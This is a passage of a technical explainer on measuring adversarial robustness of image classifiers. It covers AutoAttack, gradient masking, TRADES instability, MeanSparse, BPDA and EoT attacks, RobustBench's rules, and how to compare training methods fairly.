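The user chooses only the number of steps, which AutoAttack sets to 100.

Cross-entropy causes trouble when the network is very confident. Its gradient shrinks to nothing as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and rounding can turn it into exactly zero. A network can reach this state just by having large logits, even though scaling all the logits up changes none of its decisions. AutoAttack therefore runs APGD a second time with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

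$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_y}{z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{third}}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, $z_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest logit of any wrong class, and $z_{\text{first}}$ and $z_{\text{third}}$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. If the logits are $(10, 8, 2)$ and class 1 is correct, the DLR loss is $-2/8 = -0.25$. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves the loss at $-0.25$, but the probability of class 1 rises from 0.88 to 1 in floating-point arithmetic, so the cross-entropy gradient disappears. The DLR loss becomes positive when a wrong class has the highest logit.

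AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the DLR loss, which aims at nine wrong classes in turn and so covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) compares targeted and untargeted attacks on a robust WideResNet-28-10. Untargeted APGD reduced accuracy to 70.28% with cross-entropy and 68.23% with DLR, each in about 275 seconds. The targeted version reduced it to 67.29% but took 1,938 seconds. The paper's own untargeted attack, which starts the search with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR, reduced accuracy to 67.44% in 275 seconds, so it is fast enough to test many checkpoints during development.

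The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, rather than maximizing the loss within a fixed perturbation size. The fourth, Square Attack, changes the image at random and keeps the changes that bring it closer to being misclassified. It uses only the network's output scores, so misleading gradients don't affect it. AutoAttack runs the four in sequence, each on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

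Testing with several attacks matters because most of them fail badly on some network. One published defence had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% under targeted DLR. On another defence, FAB found no adversarial examples, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. Targeted DLR was the most reliable of the four attacks, never more than 12 percentage points behind the best attack on the same network.

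### What AutoAttack found in published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published papers. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. The result for the remaining network differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used a far more computationally intensive attack with 180 restarts.

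The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results. The last three methods had combined clean accuracy above 90% with high reported robustness.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT (original network) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.08% |
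| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.51% | 57.23% | 56.64% | 35.93% | 34.22% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.25% | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 29.35% |

TRADES lost 3.4 points and PGD-AT lost 3.0, so the stronger test hardly changed the gap between them. Most of the drop for TRADES came from the DLR loss, since APGD with cross-entropy accounted for only 1.2 points. The last three methods lost between 23 and 32 points and ended well below the original PGD-AT network. They had traded robustness for high clean accuracy, and the first attacks did not reveal the loss.

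### Gradient masking and its warning signs

An attack can fail because the budget contains no adversarial example or because the gradients don't lead to one. Gradient masking is the second case. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three mechanisms:

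- A step in the network has no useful derivative, or numerical instability corrupts it.
- The network or its preprocessing is random, so the gradient differs each time the attacker computes it.
- The defence runs a network many times in a row, feeding each output back in, and the gradient grows or shrinks out of control on the way back.

Masking can also arise without any such component, as the large logits and TRADES itself show.

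An attacker with more information or more freedom should do at least as well as one with less, and the usual warning signs follow from this principle. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains that attackers with full access to a network should beat those who see only its outputs, so it is suspicious when they don't. It is also suspicious when an attack fails with no limit on the perturbation, or when multiplying the logits by a constant changes the measured accuracy, as it did with GAIRAT.

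The absence of these signs is only weak evidence that a defense doesn't mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat a list of five such signs as a sufficient test, although the list doesn't cover every case. The comparison with black-box attacks is especially insensitive. Square Attack left the TRADES network with 59.43% accuracy, more than six points above its accuracy under AutoAttack, so masking has to be severe before Square Attack lowers accuracy more than a gradient attack does.

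Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose testing the attack instead. They plant an adversarial example and check whether the attack finds it:

1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Around a test image, draw some random points well inside the budget and others exactly at its limit.
3. Train a new last layer that separates the two groups perfectly. Each point at the limit is now an adversarial example for the image.
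4. Run the original attack on this new two-class network and count how often it succeeds. Trying random perturbations as well shows how hard the task is.

If the attack fails this test, its failure on the real defence is not evidence that the defence is robust, although it may still be. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of these defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

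*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark for the attacks themselves. AttackBench compares each attack with the best result that any attack achieved on the same network, then combines the scores across many networks.

### When TRADES overstates its own robustness

The TRADES network that Croce and Hein tested showed no serious masking, but other TRADES runs do. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 repeatedly, changing only the random seed. With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 3, they got two kinds of result:

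| Run | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable network scores higher on clean images and under PGD but is only half as robust as the other, so a developer who chose between them by PGD would pick the less robust one.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. With a learning rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-100, they found the following numbers of unstable runs:

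| Penalty weight | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| $\beta = 3$ | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| $\beta = 6$ | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Reducing the learning rate to 0.01 also helped, eliminating the unstable runs at $\beta = 3$ with batches of 128. These experiments kept the learning rate constant, but cutting it during training, as most recipes do, didn't prevent the problem at $\beta = 1$. All three such runs were unstable, with an average accuracy of 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack. The problem was rare on CIFAR-10. With batches of 256, Li and colleagues saw it in one of six runs at $\beta = 1$ and in none at $\beta = 3$ or $\beta = 6$.

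To detect masking during training, they used a measure called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. It estimates how much further the loss could rise if the attack moved from its final point $x^k$ to the best permitted point, judging by the gradient at $x^k$:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\; \nabla_x L(x^k)\big\rangle$$

For an image with two pixels, a budget of 1 and a final gradient of $(2, -1)$, the best perturbation according to this gradient is $(1, -1)$. If the attack ended there, the FOSC is zero. If it ended at $(1, 1)$, the FOSC is 2, because the second pixel is at the wrong end of its range. High values are typical of a jagged loss surface, where the gradient keeps changing direction and the attack doesn't converge. The FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero, so it can't detect masking by vanishing gradients.

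In unstable runs, the FOSC rose suddenly while accuracy under PGD hardly changed. Training accuracy on attacked images also approached accuracy on clean ones, and in some epochs exceeded it. The TRADES attack ignores the label, so it sometimes made images easier to classify. In these epochs, the gradient of the KL penalty also spiked, while that of the clean loss stayed steady. Li and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to the training attack and reached a state where most gradient-based attacks work poorly.

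Some unstable runs recovered on their own after an unusually large weight update. Li and colleagues imitate this by adding Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of an epoch if the FOSC exceeded a threshold at the end of the previous one. They also never select a checkpoint whose FOSC is above the threshold. With the same seeds, these changes raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs (20.1%). Perturbing the network's weights during training, a common remedy for overfitting, didn't solve the problem.

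They advise against fully trusting TRADES without the noise remedy as a baseline for any task with more than two classes, although their own results for CIFAR-10 at the usual $\beta$ of 6 are reassuring. The risk is greater in experiments that vary $\beta$ and measure robustness with PGD alone, because masking is most common when $\beta$ is low. Masking would make the low-$\beta$ networks look more robust than they are, and the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy look smaller.

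### Defences that AutoAttack overrates

The unstable TRADES runs didn't fool AutoAttack, because Square Attack caught them. Some defences do fool it. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, add a simple operation to a network that has already finished adversarial training:

1. For each channel of internal signals, compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the training set.
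2. Before each activation function, replace any value within $\alpha\sigma$ of $\mu$ by $\mu$ itself, and leave other values alone.
3. Choose the largest gain in robustness that leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. An $\alpha$ of about 0.2 usually works well.

The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class but can be exploited by an attacker. The operation also has a gradient of zero wherever it replaces a value with the mean. If the mean is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.2, an input of 0.6 becomes 0.5, and a slightly different input gives the same output. The gradient used by an attack therefore doesn't reflect that raising the input above 0.7 would change the output.

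Amini and colleagues acknowledged that this masks gradients and ran two checks on a ResNet-18. Accuracy under Square Attack rose from 57.4% to 60.3%, which suggested a real gain. They also designed an adaptive attack that avoids disturbing the values the operation would block. It lowered accuracy from 53.9% to 53.6%, still two points above the original network.

A stronger attack uses backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real operation when computing the network's output but replaces it with a smooth substitute, for example one that passes every value through unchanged, when computing the gradient. The attack can then push blocked values past the threshold instead of steering around them. RobustBench lists the results of APGD with BPDA for two large networks:

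| Network | Original, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Under BPDA, both networks are less robust than they were without MeanSparse. The original tests of the defence were honest and varied, but they used attacks that bypass the MeanSparse operation, whereas BPDA attacks through it by approximating its gradient.

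### Random defences need averaged gradients

If a defence adds fresh random noise to every input, that noise also affects each gradient the attacker computes. Expectation over transformation (EoT) reduces this effect by averaging the gradient over many draws of the noise before each attack step. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 0.2 and the noise in a single measurement has a standard deviation of 1. A single gradient then has the right sign 58% of the time, while an average of 20 has the right sign 81% of the time.

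Croce and Hein ran nine tests on randomised networks. They averaged 20 gradients per step in three of the tests but not in the other six, where they judged that the randomness had little influence. In all nine, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and in seven the difference was more than 10 points.

The same issue arises with one of the newest defences. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (June 2026) combined TRADES training with a preprocessor that adds Gaussian noise to the image and then smooths it many times with a bilateral filter. This filter removes noise but keeps edges by averaging each pixel with neighbours of similar colour. They argue that noise protects against adversarial examples in thin, isolated regions, while the filter protects against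 those far from any natural image, so together they cover more cases than either alone.

They report results on CIFAR-10 under ordinary AutoAttack and under a version with averaged gradients:

| Network and generated images | Without preprocessor, AutoAttack | With preprocessor, AutoAttack | With preprocessor, EoT AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4, 1 million | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
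| WideResNet-28-10, 1 million | 61.60% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 20 million | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WideResNet-82-12, 50 million | 71.41% (150 million images) | 74.32% | 73.00% |

Averaging the gradients removes more than half of the apparent gain for the smallest network. For the largest, it lowers accuracy under attack from 74.32%, which would be a record, to 73.00%, which is below the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network. Clean accuracy, at 90.12%, is also 3.6 points below that network's. The remaining advantage is efficiency, since Stalder and colleagues used a smaller network, a sixth of the generated images and under a third of the training epochs.

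Even the EoT figures are uncertain, for two reasons. First, Stalder and colleagues' baselines are weaker than the published ones. RobustBench lists 67.31% for the WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million images, not 64.40%, which reduces the gain under EoT from 6.5 points to 3.6. Second, the team suspects that the filter masks gradients, an effect that averaging over the noise doesn't remove. When they tested this with an attack that leaves out the noise and works around the filter, the preprocessor still improved robustness at the usual budget, but its unusually large advantage at bigger budgets disappeared. Developers of other defences would have good reason to try stronger combinations of BPDA and EoT on this one, as happened with MeanSparse.

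### RobustBench's rules and its "best known" column

RobustBench tries to avoid these problems by restricting which defences it accepts. According to Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a classifier must satisfy three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- It is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output.
- It doesn't run an optimisation loop to classify an image.

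Stalder and colleagues' preprocessor breaks the second rule, so they can compare it with leaderboard entries but can't enter it. MeanSparse, which blocks only some gradients, was accepted. The rules would also allow dummy classes, which are deterministic and have ordinary gradients. Meeting the conditions makes AutoAttack more likely to work but doesn't guarantee it.

The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves, at a fixed budget for each data set, and flag results that look unreliable. They encourage others to submit stronger attacks. A "best known" column gives the lowest robust accuracy from any accepted evaluation. In the April 2026 list for CIFAR-10, this value is more than one percentage point below the AutoAttack result for only four of 99 entries. Two are the MeanSparse networks. The third adds a neural differential equation to an existing robust network. Its robust accuracy fell from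 71.28% to 64.20% when the evaluators attacked the original network and transferred the adversarial examples to the modified one. The fourth, a defence with a discontinuous activation function, fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

For the other 95 entries, the close agreement is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the "best known" attack is only the best so far, and nobody may have tried an adaptive one. Plain adversarial training with a new loss term is less likely to have an undiscovered weakness, because it has no unusual component to exploit. A defence that changes the network's outputs, adds randomness or inserts a step without a useful gradient needs testing with an adaptive attack before readers can put much trust in its AutoAttack figure.

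### Comparing methods on equal terms

A reliable attack measures the robustness of a trained network, but it doesn't show which part of the training recipe produced it. HAT, for example, has several entries on RobustBench, with AutoAttack accuracy ranging from 57.09% for a small network trained with a million generated images to 62.83% for a WideResNet-34-10 trained with extra photographs. Without extra data, a ResNet-18 reaches 49.08%, almost 14 points below the WideResNet trained with the same method.

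To isolate a new loss or target, everything else has to match. The next table gives the size of some typical differences on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, taken from RobustBench and from the experiments of Wang, Liu and colleagues (architecture), Huang and colleagues (epochs), and Wu and colleagues (weight averaging and checkpoints):

| What differs | Example | Effect on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
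| Architecture | ResNet-18 → WideResNet-28-10, PGD-AT | +4.2 points |
| Training images | 1 million older → 20 million newer generated images | +6.6 points |
| Epochs | 400 → 800, with 1 million generated images | +0.6 points |
| Weight averaging | Off → on, WideResNet-34-10 | +1.9 points |
| Checkpoint | Last → best, ResNet-18 | +5.6 points |

Most new losses raise accuracy under AutoAttack by less than two points, so any of these differences could produce or hide such a gain. The checkpoint rule needs particular care. Both methods should select checkpoints on held-out images, and running a short Square Attack alongside PGD would help avoid selecting one with masked gradients.

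Small differences in accuracy can also arise by chance. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. If two networks differ on 10% of them under attack, with one right and the other wrong, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.3 points. Variation between training runs adds to this error. A lead of a few tenths of a point, with one training run per method, is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

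Even when the networks are matched, a comparison can mislead if the methods sit at different points on the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. A hypothetical method with 86.1% clean accuracy and 47.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD gains 4.4 points of clean accuracy and loses 3.6 points of robust accuracy relative to TRADES at $\beta = 5$ in the original ResNet-18 sweep. This doesn't show that the method improves the trade-off, because TRADES also gains clean accuracy at lower $\beta$. It reached 87.0% clean and 44.7% robust accuracy at $\beta = 1$, and 85.2% and 48.2% at $\beta = 2$. Halfway between these points, TRADES would have 86.1% clean accuracy and about 46.5% robust accuracy, so the new method's advantage is about half a point of robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy.

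The fair way to compare two methods is to train each at several penalty weights, measure every network with AutoAttack, and compare the two resulting curves of robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy. This takes several times as much compute as a single comparison, which is probably why few papers do it. Yang, Kong and Kim's sweep for ARoW is one exception.

### What summary scores hide

Some comparisons reduce the two accuracies to one number. With $c$ for clean accuracy and $r$ for robust accuracy, the usual choices are the mean $(c+r)/2$ and the harmonic mean $2cr/(c+r)$. For the PGD-AT ResNet-18 of Wang, Liu and colleagues and the HAT ResNet-18 from its developers' repository, they give:

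| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 82.92% | 46.74% | 64.83 | 59.78 |
| HAT | 84.90% | 49.08% | 66.99 | 62.20 |

HAT is ahead on both accuracies, so any sensible score would rank it first. The choice of score matters when one accuracy rises and the other falls. The mean weights them equally, which is right if attackers perturb half of all inputs. A photo-sorting program faces far fewer attacks than that, and a malware filter may face more. The harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower accuracy. Near the PGD-AT result, one point of robust accuracy counts as much as $(82.92/46.74)^2$, or about 3.1, points of clean accuracy, and there is no obvious practical reason for that ratio.

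A combined score can also stay nearly constant while clean and robust accuracy change substantially. In the original TRADES sweep, clean and robust accuracy move in opposite directions by more than five points each between $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, yet their mean stays between 65.8 and 66.8. The mean is highest at $\beta = 3$ and the harmonic mean at $\beta = 4$. Neither score shows which classes lost accuracy or how the model performs just beyond the perturbation budget, where HAT's helper examples could do harm.

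A more basic problem is that the scores for PGD-AT and HAT come from papers that used different training recipes. Liang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each method under the same recipe and got 83.50% and 47.67% for PGD-AT, and 85.95% and 47.28% for HAT. HAT's lead falls from 2.2 points to 1.0 in the mean, and from 2.4 points to 0.3 in the harmonic mean.
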